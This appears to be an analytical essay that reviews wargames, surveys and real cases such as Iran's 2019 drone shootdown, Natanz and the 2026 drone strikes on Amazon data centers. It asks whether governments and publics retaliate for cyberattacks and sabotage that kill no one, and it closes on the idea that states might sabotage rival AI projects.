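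A critique from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organization, raises a broader objection to the Atlantic Council paper's claim that cyber options help to de-escalate militarized disputes. It calls the claim an extrapolation because the researchers did not design their studies to test whether cyber operations have that effect during a crisis. The games show that few people want to escalate at first, but not what would happen after one side launched its cyber operation and the other had to respond.

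### Teams that left cyberattacks unanswered

The most striking restraint appeared in strategic games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* analyzes six of them. Each game placed 150 to 200 US government experts and senior leaders in an international crisis and let them use any instrument of national power. The adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players varied from game to game.

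In all six games, the adversary launched large cyberattacks, some of them with "nuclear effects" in allied countries, and the American team never responded. In five games, players used offensive cyber operations only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. Players were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack, and many feared that a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. One player said that cyber is "different psychologically."

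The organizers told the Naval War College players who had attacked them, so doubt about the attacker can't explain their restraint. In the surveys, some of the leniency toward cyberattacks may come from respondents assuming doubt that the scenario didn't mention, but part of it probably remains even when the attacker is known.

The result is limited evidence for two reasons. First, it comes from only six team decisions. If each team had a one in three chance of retaliating, there would still be about a 9% chance that none of the six did. Second, the crises escalated into armed conflict, so a team that ignored a cyberattack may have been fighting the adversary anyway and could have seen its military campaign as a sufficient answer.

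Schneider suggests three possible reasons for the restraint:

- The United States is vulnerable to cyberattacks but has great economic and conventional military power, so it can absorb a cyberattack and would gain little from a cyber contest.
- Officials may have come to think of cyber weapons as similar to nuclear ones, partly because the military command responsible for nuclear weapons long oversaw cyber operations too.
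- Cyberattacks may not provoke the gut reaction that people have to physical threats.

The first reason would apply mainly to the United States, and the games had no foreign teams for comparison. The second explains why players hesitated to use cyber weapons, but not why they left cyberattacks unanswered, since people would expect a response to a nuclear attack. The third fits the player's remark, but Shandler, Gross and Canetti found that members of the public were almost equally distressed by cyberattacks and conventional attacks with the same outcome. Officials may react differently, or feel the same distress and set it aside.

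The leader's personality also mattered. In the sixth game, the leader of the American team accepted much more risk, attacked domestic and military targets with cyber weapons early and followed with a large conventional offensive. Because a real crisis has only one president, the average across games is not a reliable prediction. Schneider told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that people worried in the early 2010s that features of cyber operations such as uncertain attribution would set off conflicts, but that people in her wargames reacted to them in very unusual ways.

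*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, describes more recent games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, in which US policymakers faced a deadly cyberattack. It concludes that policymakers have no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. If so, the restraint in earlier games may have come partly from not knowing what to do, and it could disappear if a government adopted a clear policy of striking back.

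### When a team has a weapon it trusts

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider and colleagues, describes a 580-player wargame that tested how the weapons available to a government affect its choices, a question public surveys leave out. Players worked in 115 teams, most of four to six people, and each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country called Our State. Its neighbor, Other State, was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons. About 71% of the players were American, and 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience. They included people from government, the military, industry and universities.

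In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State and announces that it now rules the region. In the second, it invades Our State and mobilizes its nuclear forces. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 possible actions.

The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber exploit, a way to break into Other State's nuclear command system and stop it from launching. Some learned that Other State had such an exploit against them. Some were in both situations, and some were in neither.

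Teams responded to the loss of territory in the first scenario mostly with diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves. About 40% included cyberattacks on military targets, 30% included cyberattacks on civilian targets, and none used nuclear weapons. After the invasion, 85% planned air attacks and 78% planned naval attacks, but only 37% planned to invade Other State in return. In both scenarios, teams usually said their goal was to restore the status quo.

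Having an exploit made teams bolder, while being vulnerable to one tended to make them more careful:

| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The nuclear percentages come from about ten teams at most, so the exact figures are uncertain, but all of those teams are unlikely to have had an exploit by chance. Many players whose team was vulnerable and had no exploit said the vulnerability made them more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, often because they doubted their weapons would work. Some vulnerable teams took a different risk by planning to let lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems launch nuclear weapons.

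Players trusted the exploit much more than its description justified. It had a high chance of success but would work for an unknown length of time. By the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it. Just over 30% of teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players called the exploit less escalatory because it was covert.

This is almost the opposite of what happened at the Naval War College, where players thought cyberattacks might lead to nuclear war and avoided them. The results may differ because the later game described a specific weapon that was likely to succeed. Attitudes could also have changed, or the mix of players could explain the difference, since the Naval War College games used only American government experts and leaders.

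Neither a vulnerability nor an exploit is an attack, so the game doesn't measure retaliation for a cyberattack. But it suggests that a government's response to sabotage that causes no casualties may depend on whether it has a weapon its advisers believe is effective, hard to trace and unlikely to start a war. Officials with such a weapon might use it even if the public wasn't demanding retaliation.

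#### Instead of an air strike or alongside one

A cyber response lowers the risk of war only if it replaces something more violent. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2022), in *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang*, use wargames to study whether cyber operations substitute for other military and foreign policy tools by creating similar effects with less risk. The evidence from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* is mixed. Of the 43 teams that described plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 20 planned to use only the cyber exploit, 19 planned to combine it with other attacks, and four planned attacks without it.

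The public's preference for answering cyberattacks with cyberattacks may be less reassuring than it looks, because survey respondents who pick a cyberattack from a list can't also pick an air strike, while a cabinet can order both.

### Cadets and a deadly attack

Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, most of whom will become junior officers. Junior officers don't set national strategy, but they help choose targets, and Sukin and Hedgecock argue that a decision about retaliating for a small attack on troops abroad would probably start with officers in the field.

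The cadets read about an attack on US forces in Somalia. The casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The researchers varied whether it was a "cyberattack" or an "armed attack", and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. Cadets then chose their preferred response. They could pick a physical attack, a cyberattack or sanctions, each aimed at either the state or the insurgents, or they could denounce the attack or do nothing.

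Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish the likelihood of escalation, which is how often people choose a response that goes beyond the original attack, from the intensity of retaliation, which is how forceful the chosen response is. On a ten-step ladder, answering a step 1 attack with a step 2 response is an escalation and answering a step 9 attack with a step 8 response is not, but step 8 is far more violent than step 2. The likelihood of retaliation is a third measure, which is how often people respond with any kind of punishment, whether or not it goes beyond the attack. Lin-Greenberg's drone teams, for instance, all responded to their loss, but none with strikes.

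Cadets escalated more often after the attacks that were easier to deny:

| Attack | Escalated | De-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 40.7% | 26.1% |
| Armed attack | 5.0% | 43.0% |
| By insurgents (both kinds) | 27.5% | 26.1% |
| By the Iranian army | 13.5% | 51.2% |

The 40.7% does not by itself show that cyberattacks are much more dangerous than armed ones, because Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as an escalation if it went from cyber to physical means or from insurgents to their state sponsor. A cadet who chose to bomb the insurgents had therefore escalated after a cyberattack, but not after an armed attack by the same insurgents.

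If every cadet wanted to bomb the insurgents regardless of what had happened, the measure would show that 100% escalated after cyberattacks and 0% after armed ones, although the type of attack had no effect on anyone's choice. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge that their list of responses leaves more room to escalate after some attacks than others. They also show that cadets weren't choosing at random, but cadets with a fixed preference would pass that test too.

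The choices themselves are more informative. Sukin and Hedgecock report that a third of cadets answered cyberattacks with physical force and that 12% answered armed attacks with cyber operations. Combining those figures with their regression results gives rough estimates for the rest:

| Preferred response | After a cyberattack | After an armed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | 33% | 60% |
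| Cyberattack | 44% | 12% |
| Sanctions, denunciation or nothing | 23% | 28% |

Cadets were about as likely to want a military response after a cyberattack as after an armed attack. Support was about 6 points higher after the cyberattack, a difference just short of statistical significance. But many cadets who would have answered an armed attack with bombs answered a cyberattack with hacking.

Kreps and Schneider's experiment found less public support for air strikes after a cyberattack, but left open whether the public wanted less retaliation or a different kind. The cadets chose a different kind, though this result may not carry over to the public.

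#### Who gets the blame

Who carried out the attack also affected how strongly cadets wanted to retaliate. When it was the Iranian army, 27% wanted a physical attack on Iran. When it was a group sponsored by Iran, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets in that condition thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. When an insurgent group had no named sponsor, 72% wanted to retaliate against the group and 8% against the state they thought most likely to be behind it. A state that uses a proxy can therefore avoid much of the retaliation even when people think they know who is responsible.

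Only 27% of the cadets chose to bomb Iran, even though the attacker was known and there were American casualties. They had to choose a single response, so more of them might have accepted an attack on Iran if asked about it separately.

Cadets often mentioned proportion, killing and escalation when explaining their choices. Many wanted to discourage another attack without starting a larger war. One wrote that "to do nothing lets them think it's okay to do it again" but that a physical attack might escalate the conflict too much. Players in Lin-Greenberg's game who had lost only a drone gave much the same reasons.

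Every version had the same number of casualties, so the experiment can't show how cadets would react to an attack that harmed nobody. The scenario also didn't explain how a cyberattack had hurt soldiers and civilians in a coastal city. Cadets who found that implausible may have imagined a less serious event, which would make the means of attack seem more important than it is.

### How elites judge the seriousness of an attack

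Lin-Greenberg's *Evaluating Escalation* (2023) examines how political elites in the United States, Singapore and India rank military actions. According to Sukin and Hedgecock's summary, elites place actions higher on the escalation ladder when the actions cause more casualties or are more physically present and visible on the battlefield.

If two attacks do the same damage, elites may therefore consider the more visible one more serious. This is closer to the means-based view than to the effects-based view, though visibility isn't the same as the choice of weapon. The evidence from Singapore and India makes it less likely that only Americans think this way.

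However, a ranking of actions by how escalatory they are does not show which one officials would choose. An official could prefer an air strike to a cyberattack because it is more escalatory and would therefore send a clearer message. The ranking helps to predict which responses officials will regard as dangerous, but not how much danger they will accept.

### Are officials more restrained than the public?

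Officers and cadets tend to favor force more than civilians do, according to research by Tyler Jost and colleagues that Sukin and Hedgecock cite. In Sukin and Hedgecock's own sample, 61.5% of cadets agreed that anyone who kills Americans deserves to be killed, and cadets with more vengeful attitudes were more likely to escalate. Based on these attitudes alone, one would expect military professionals to want harsher retaliation than the public.

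The games and surveys don't show this clearly. After a cyberattack that killed thousands, 42% of Kreps and Schneider's respondents supported air strikes, and 55% did after a conventional attack. Among the cadets, a third chose physical force after a cyberattack with far fewer casualties, and about 60% did after a conventional attack. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the public could support air strikes along with other options, while the cadets had to pick one. The forced choice probably explains much of why the type of attack made a larger difference among cadets (about 27 points) than among the public (13 points).

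Schneider's teams of experts at the Naval War College were more restrained than either group, since they never retaliated for a cyberattack. The public came closest to this in a study Marks reported, where people were often unwilling to endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike. Even in that study, though, a large minority supported bombing.

Experience could explain why experts who favor force in general are careful in a particular crisis. They may be more likely to think about what the adversary will do next, and players in the Naval War College games repeatedly raised concerns about escalation. Group discussion could also explain this caution. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, one player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. A survey would have recorded that player's support for nuclear use,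 while the game recorded the team's vote against it.

Nobody has distinguished between these explanations by giving the same crisis to experts and ordinary citizens, both alone and in groups. Schneider and colleagues had a sample varied enough to compare players by expertise, but left a detailed comparison to future research. They note only that the teams that used the exploit included nuclear and cyber experts as well as students and ordinary citizens.

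### What a game can show

Players know that nobody will die because of their decisions, and they face no election, grieving families or generals who threaten to resign. Schneider and colleagues argue that a game is still more realistic than a questionnaire, because players spend hours in the scenario and have to persuade one another. But teams in their game had no opponent who could respond, so an overconfident team could stay overconfident even if its plan would have gone badly wrong.

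Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, argue that good scenarios for cyber games are hard to write, and the resulting data hard to use, because the field changes quickly and knowledge about cyber weapons is split among specialists. Schechter also worked on the 580-player game. A designer who doesn't know what a cyberattack could really do may give players a weapon that is too strong or too weak. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* deliberately used an unusually powerful exploit to test whether even an extreme cyber weapon would affect decisions, so its percentages describe a worst case.

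#### When a survey and a game disagree

The choice of method can also change the result. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, tested this with SIGNAL, an online game in which three players each run an invented country on a map and try to build infrastructure, gather resources and hold territory over five rounds. Two of the players have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, their nuclear weapons were all high-yield. In another 216, they also had nuclear weapons with tailored effects, such as a low explosive yield.

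Reddie and Goldblum gave survey respondents the same choice of weapons as players in the wargame, in scenarios about military bases, cyber operations and nuclear threats. Having the tailored weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but this effect was weaker in the game. In both, people used the smaller weapons in place of the larger ones.

The disagreement doesn't prove the survey wrong. Players in SIGNAL lose points by wasting resources and face their opponents' responses, which may make them cautious in ways a real leader would be too. But they are also trying to win a game, and a leader has different aims. Reddie and Goldblum recruited players partly through Mechanical Turk and a university laboratory, so SIGNAL is better evidence of how the format affects decisions than of how experts differ from the public.

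If the same thing happened with retaliation, the large effects in some of the surveys could shrink once people had to face an opponent. Lin-Greenberg's drone studies are slight evidence against this, since his wargames and surveys pointed in the same direction. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, discuss a related problem, that successful deterrence leaves researchers no evidence to study. Their War on the Rocks article describes Tantalus, a newer game their team built to compare how well deterrence works in cyberspace and elsewhere. Players can use cyber, nuclear and conventional operations.

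#### The missing comparison

Most of the games were about nuclear stability or cyber strategy, so their designers had little reason to vary the death toll:

| Study | Who chose | Cyber element of the crisis or attack varied | Deaths varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Purple game | Students, officers, officials | Yes | No |
| Naval War College games | US government experts and leaders | No | No |
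| 580-player nuclear game | Mixed professionals and students | No (only cyber capabilities) | No |
| Cadet survey | West Point cadets | Yes | No |
| Drone games | People with military experience | No | Yes |

The only direct evidence about the lethality effect among people with military training comes from Lin-Greenberg's work on aircraft. Researchers could help fill this gap by adding a version of the cadet survey in which the attack destroys equipment but injures nobody, while keeping the Somalia setting, the three attackers and the list of responses. If cadets then wanted sanctions instead of strikes, that would suggest that deaths increase support for military force. If they still wanted to attack the insurgents, the drone result would seem more specific to cheap, replaceable machines.

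## What governments did after attacks that killed no one

Public demand for retaliation affects events only if leaders respond to it. This is hard to check from historical cases, because a president who bombs another country with public support may have followed the public or persuaded it. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, avoided this problem by asking members of the Israeli parliament to consider a crisis and randomly varying what the members were told about public opinion. The members were more willing to use military force when the public favored it, and they believed that defying the public would do them serious political harm.

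In a second experiment, Israeli and American citizens judged parties or candidates whose features varied at random. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic and religious policy, and far more than gender, race or experience. Voters can therefore influence the use of force by pressuring current leaders and by electing different ones.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of nuclear threats, cites this experiment and work by Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia as evidence that public opinion constrains policymakers. The constraint may be weaker in practice, because the researchers told the parliamentarians what the public wanted, while a leader in a real crisis often has to guess before any polls have been done.

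Shandler (2026), in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, argues that leaders can satisfy the public with limited action. Audience costs are the approval a leader loses by threatening force and then backing down. Participants in his survey experiment rated a president who had used either cyber or conventional force. They accepted even minor cyberattacks with little practical effect as forceful enough to fulfill a threat.

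If both findings hold, leaders feel pressure to respond but are fairly free to choose how. They may have less freedom after a deadly attack. Shandler's experiment was about following through on a threat, and in Lin-Greenberg's wargame, players who had lost an aircrew rejected cyber operations as too weak.

### Eight attacks

Most of the real cases that allow a comparison involve Iran, as attacker or victim.

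| Attack | Deaths | Who was blamed | Response | Polling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shootdown of a US drone, June 2019 | None | Iran, which said it did it | Cyber operations and sanctions; air strikes canceled | 24% wanted military action |
| Strike on Saudi oil plants, September 2019 | None reported | Iran, which denied it | US sanctions and troop deployments | No poll known |
| Rocket attack on a base in Iraq, December 2019 | One American | An Iraqi militia backed by Iran | Air strikes, then the killing of an Iranian general | 42% supported the killing, 33% opposed it |
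| Iranian missiles fired at US troops in Iraq, January 2020 | None | Iran, which said it did it | Sanctions | No poll known |
| Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | One Iranian | Israel, which did not claim it | Higher uranium enrichment, fewer inspections | No poll known |
| Sabotage at Natanz, April 2021 | None reported | Israel, which did not claim it | Still higher enrichment | No poll known |
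| Cyberattack on Albania, July 2022 | None | Iran, which denied it | Albania cut diplomatic relations | No poll known |
| Drone strikes on Amazon data centers, March 2026 | None reported; Amazon did not say | Iran | No separate response known; the US was already bombing Iran | Polls on the war only |

### The drone and the contractor

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone that it said had entered its airspace. The United States said the drone was over international waters. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off. He said the strikes would have killed about 150 people, which was "not proportionate" to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He had told reporters it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. An Iranian commander claimed his forces could have hit a crewed American plane nearby and chose not to.

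The United States still retaliated. According to Good Authority, it carried out two covert cyber operations that seem to have targeted Iran's missile sites and its military command and control. It also imposed new sanctions. Lin-Greenberg's drone teams responded similarly, although none of them chose a cyberattack.

Several pollsters asked Americans about the crisis within days. In a Hill-HarrisX poll reported by The Hill, 19% of voters wanted a limited military strike, 5% wanted a declaration of war, and 58% preferred a non-military response. Most of that 58% wanted negotiations, and only 9% of all voters wanted no action. In a second poll, reported in Politico's *Voters back Trump decision to nix Iran strike*, 65% supported Trump's decision to call off the strike and 14% opposed it.

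The second poll also asked about further military action in Iran, which 59% of Republicans, 28% of independents and 23% of Democrats supported. If the three groups were about equal in size, overall support was roughly 37%, compared with 24% in the first poll. The difference probably comes from the wording, since the first poll offered negotiations as an alternative.

Both polls began after Trump had called off the strikes, so neither shows what the public wanted before he decided, and some of his supporters may have just agreed with him. YouGov found bipartisan support for the decision but also reported that many Americans would have supported a tough response, so approval might also have looked high if he had bombed Iran. It is also unclear how much the likely death toll mattered to him, since *Why did Trump decide against airstrikes on Iran?* (Allen and Martinez-Machain, 2019) gives several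 possible reasons for his change of mind.

Six months later, on December 27, rockets hit a military base near Kirkuk in Iraq. They killed an American contractor and wounded several US soldiers. The United States blamed Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia backed by Iran, and two days later bombed five of its sites, killing about 25 people. Militia supporters then stormed the grounds of the US embassy in Baghdad. On January 3, 2020, an American drone killed General Qasem Soleimani, who ran Iran's operations abroad.

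The same president faced the same rival in both crises, and he used lethal force only after an American had died. This fits the lethality effect in the surveys, but the death was not the only difference:

- Rockets had hit bases with American troops repeatedly that autumn, so the December attack was one of a series.
- Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had publicly warned two weeks earlier that attacks harming Americans would bring a decisive response. Ignoring the death would have meant backing down.
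- The first air strikes hit a militia, which is less dangerous to bomb than Iran itself.
- The attack on the embassy came between the air strikes and the killing of Soleimani, so one death can't explain the whole sequence.

AllSides' *Americans say Soleimani's killing made US less safe, Trump 'reckless' on Iran* (2020) summarizes a poll in which 42% of Americans supported the killing, 33% opposed it and 25% didn't know what to think. A majority called Trump's behavior toward Iran reckless. The 42% isn't comparable with the 24% who wanted military action in June, because approving of a strike that has already happened is easier than asking for one.

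Iran replied on January 8 by firing ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Nobody died, though doctors later diagnosed brain injuries in more than 100 soldiers. Trump responded with sanctions. Iran attacked openly and could easily have killed people, so the case seems to conflict with the finding that officers want a harsher response when an attack endangers lives. But Iran had warned the Iraqi government beforehand, which gave the troops time to take shelter. Trump had also just killed Iran's most prominent general and may have been willing to let Iran strike last.

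### Natanz and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

Iran was the target of both attacks in the second pair. In November 2020, attackers used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the leading scientist in Iran's past nuclear weapons work. In April 2021, an explosion cut power to the enrichment plant at Natanz, which Stuxnet had also attacked, and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel for both.

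Within days of the killing, Iran's parliament passed a law that limited international inspections and required uranium enrichment to 20%. Lawmakers had drafted the law earlier, so the killing probably sped up its passage. Two days after the explosion at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%, much closer to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Israeli media also blamed Iran for an attack that week on an Israeli-owned cargo ship off the United Arab Emirates.

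Iran's nuclear response was stronger after the sabotage than after the killing, the opposite of what we would expect if deaths decided how hard it hit back. The comparison is loose, because Iran was already enriching uranium to 20% by April and 60% was a natural next step. Iran may have held back militarily after the killing because Joe Biden was about to take office and might revive the 2015 nuclear deal. The sabotage also damaged the enrichment program, and enriching further was an obvious way to show that the sabotage had failed.

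Public demand probably had less influence in Iran than it would in a democracy, because Iranian leaders do not face the same kind of election. The experiments by Tomz and colleagues cover only Israel and the United States.

### Costly attacks without deaths

In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais, briefly halving the kingdom's output and cutting world supply by about 5%. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that Iran supports, claimed the attack, but Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran. Trump said the United States was "locked and loaded". He then sanctioned Iran's central bank and sent more troops and air defenses to the region. The Washington Post reported that his administration was also considering retaliating with a cyberattack.

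Leal and Musgrave's respondents wanted as much retaliation for billions of dollars in damage as for several deaths. The US government answered the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities with sanctions and deployments, but the loss was mostly Saudi, so American voters had less reason to demand retaliation. To retaliate, Saudi Arabia would have had to fight a neighbor that had just shown it could hit the center of the Saudi economy.

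Albania had far less military power than Saudi Arabia but took a stronger diplomatic step. In July 2022, hackers shut down many of its government's online services. In September, after an investigation with American help, Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran, cut diplomatic relations and gave Iranian diplomats 24 hours to leave. It was the first time a country had publicly broken off relations over a cyberattack. The United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry. Rama later said he had considered invoking NATO's mutual defense clause, but he did not. Albania had little trade or other business with Iran, so cutting relations did it less harm than it might seem.

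#### American restraint after cyberattacks

Kaminska (2021), in *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, asks why the United States usually does so little after cyberattacks despite its many options. The NotPetya malware, which Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and cost an estimated $10 billion. The US government called it the most destructive cyberattack in history and promised consequences. It sanctioned five organizations and 19 people, but the same sanctions also punished election interference and other hacks, and the Obama administration had already penalized many of the targets.

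Kaminska's explanation is that the United States is a "risk society", preoccupied with avoiding the side effects of its own technology. Officials worry about blaming the wrong country, and the investigation can take so long that a strong response no longer makes sense. They also worry that malware sent in reply will spread to unintended targets or provoke a counterattack on the United States, which depends heavily on computers.

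Her account attributes weak retaliation partly to official caution, rather than entirely to public indifference. A senior Obama official said of the response to Russia's interference in the 2016 election, "I feel like we sort of choked". James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, wrote that the response was not commensurate with what Russia had done. Weak retaliation therefore doesn't show that the public wanted little, though officials may have found caution easier because few voters were calling for more.

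Britain was similarly restrained after the WannaCry malware hit its health service in 2017, forcing hospitals to cancel about 20,000 appointments and operations. The government promised consequences for whoever was responsible, but its only publicly known response was to name the attacker and condemn the attack.

Iran, by contrast, probably did retaliate for Stuxnet, which killed no one as far as is known. According to Kaminska, the US National Security Agency saw Iran's cyberattacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013 as retaliation for Western actions against its nuclear program, presumably including Stuxnet. The agency also saw Iran's destructive attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco in August 2012 as retaliation for a similar attack on Iran's own oil sector that April. Iran's response to Stuxnet came later and was also a cyberattack, and the link between the two became public only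 through a leaked document.

Kaminska acknowledges that the United States may also have retaliated in secret. She thinks a major cyber response would probably have come to light, because malware tends to spread and security companies look for it, but a small one might have stayed secret.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with drones and missiles against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1, drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*, this was probably the first publicly confirmed case of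 combat damaging a large data center run by a US company.

#### Damage and outages

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires damaged them further. Amazon first attributed the outage to connectivity and power problems, and later confirmed that drones had hit its buildings, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. About 60 AWS services failed or slowed down. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region were disrupted.

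AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that an accident at one should not affect the others. Customers who spread their work across zones can usually keep running if one fails, but in the UAE the drones hit two of the three. Even so, *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) described the disruption as localized and limited compared with earlier worldwide AWS software failures.

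Amazon's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April and went entirely offline. At the end of that month, Amazon still expected to restore service within several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). On September 15, Amazon announced that data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones, was permanently lost. Amazon said most customers had moved before the losses became permanent, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

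The delay matters for public demand because anger is usually strongest in the first week. That week, people heard about failed apps and a recovery in progress. Amazon did not announce a permanent loss until six months later.

#### Were there casualties?

There were no reports of deaths at the data centers, but Amazon did not say whether anyone had been hurt. When DefenseScoop asked whether the strikes had harmed or killed staff in either country, the company's spokesperson referred it to general updates on the outage. Probably nobody died, since a death would have been hard to keep quiet. But it is not confirmed that the attacks caused no casualties, and people following the news at the time had no official statement that everyone was safe.

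#### Motive and later threats

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centers in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". AWS would not comment on the claim. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including an AI model it uses for intelligence, but nobody has publicly established that the strikes affected this work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps the military's classified and sensitive work in the United States. He thinks Iran used the drones mainly as a political and economic weapon, to frighten the region and pressure the United States to stop its attacks.

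The US bombing campaign did not stop Iran from making threats or attacking again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that they could target American companies in the Gulf, and days later claimed an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's site after an Iranian attack.

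#### How governments responded

No government appears to have announced a strike, sanction or protest specifically in response to the data center attacks. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately respond when DefenseScoop asked about the attacks. The UAE's best-documented reaction is to revise plans for a huge AI campus, and it is considering spreading out the buildings, putting some underground and making them blast-resistant, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

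No published poll seems to have asked Americans or Gulf residents what should follow the attacks on the data centers. Polls about the war show that it was unpopular in the United States:

- In March, just under half of Americans opposed air strikes on Iranian leaders and military targets, and about three in ten favored them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- In June, 65% disapproved of how Trump was handling Iran, as Fortune (2026) reported.
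- A Gallup poll that month found that 34% approved of the military action, according to KTVU's *Poll reveals how public support for Iran war compares* (2026).

The attacks on Amazon evidently did not produce majority support for the war. This is weak evidence of their effect on public opinion, because many people probably never heard of them, and those who did had many other reasons to support or oppose the war.

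### Why a war hides the response

To learn how much retaliation the data center strikes caused, one would have to compare what happened with the same war in which Iran left the data centers alone:

effect of the strikes = R(war, data centers hit) − R(war, data centers spared),

where R is the level of retaliation. Only the first term is observable. A comparison over time can't replace the second, because the war was a day old when the drones hit.

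The United States was also already bombing Iran every day, which left the president few visible ways to add a response to a burned server hall. If he did nothing more, the public might have wanted no response, or might have felt that the bombing was enough. An increase in US air strikes in March wouldn't have shown what the public wanted either, because Iran was also attacking US bases, airports, hotels, and oil and gas plants. The Naval War College games have the same problem, because their crises also turned into armed conflict.

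Iran launched the drone strikes in retaliation. Americans who thought their government had started the war may have seen a damaged data center as a predictable consequence of it, and they might judge an unprovoked attack in peacetime more harshly. Iran attacked the host states' territory over a war that the United States and Israel had begun, and the buildings it hit belonged to an American company, so the host states' restraint is weak evidence of what the United States would do after an attack on its own soil.

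### Power, blame and selection

Excluding the Amazon strikes because of the war, the table has five attacks that killed no one and two that killed someone. Only the rocket attack in Iraq, one of the two deadly attacks, led the victim's government to openly carry out air strikes. If deaths made no difference, there would still be a 2 in 7 chance (about 29%) that the one attack answered this way was deadly. The pattern fits the idea that deaths make such a response more likely, but it would not be surprising if they had no effect.

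The cases are also a biased sample. States tend to avoid attacks that they expect to draw a harsh response, as Iran's claim to have spared the crewed plane suggests, so the attacks that do happen are disproportionately those that victims tolerate. Secret retaliation makes victims look more restrained than they are. Well-known cases, on the other hand, may make retaliation look more common than it is, because attacks that provoke a dramatic response get more attention.

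The cases differ in the countries' power and in attribution as well as in death toll. Albania could not have bombed Iran, and Saudi Arabia would have risked its oil industry by retaliating. After the strike on Saudi Arabia, the sabotage at Natanz and the cyberattack on Albania, the attacker either denied involvement or did not claim responsibility. Any of these factors could explain a mild response, even if the absence of deaths played no part.

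In the two remaining cases, the drone shootdown and the missile attack in Iraq, the victim was the stronger side and Iran admitted what it had done. Critics thought the response to the shootdown was too weak. Tira (2019), in *The US Cyberattack on Iran*, argued that answering only with a cyberattack made the United States look deterred by risks and costs. Trump said he had stopped air strikes only ten minutes before they were due to begin.

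## Would casualty-free sabotage of a data center go unanswered?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival states will sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects, and that the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. A country that alone had superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might be able to overpower even nuclear-armed rivals, so they expect that no great power would wait for that. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The threatened measures escalate from covert interference in a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centers.

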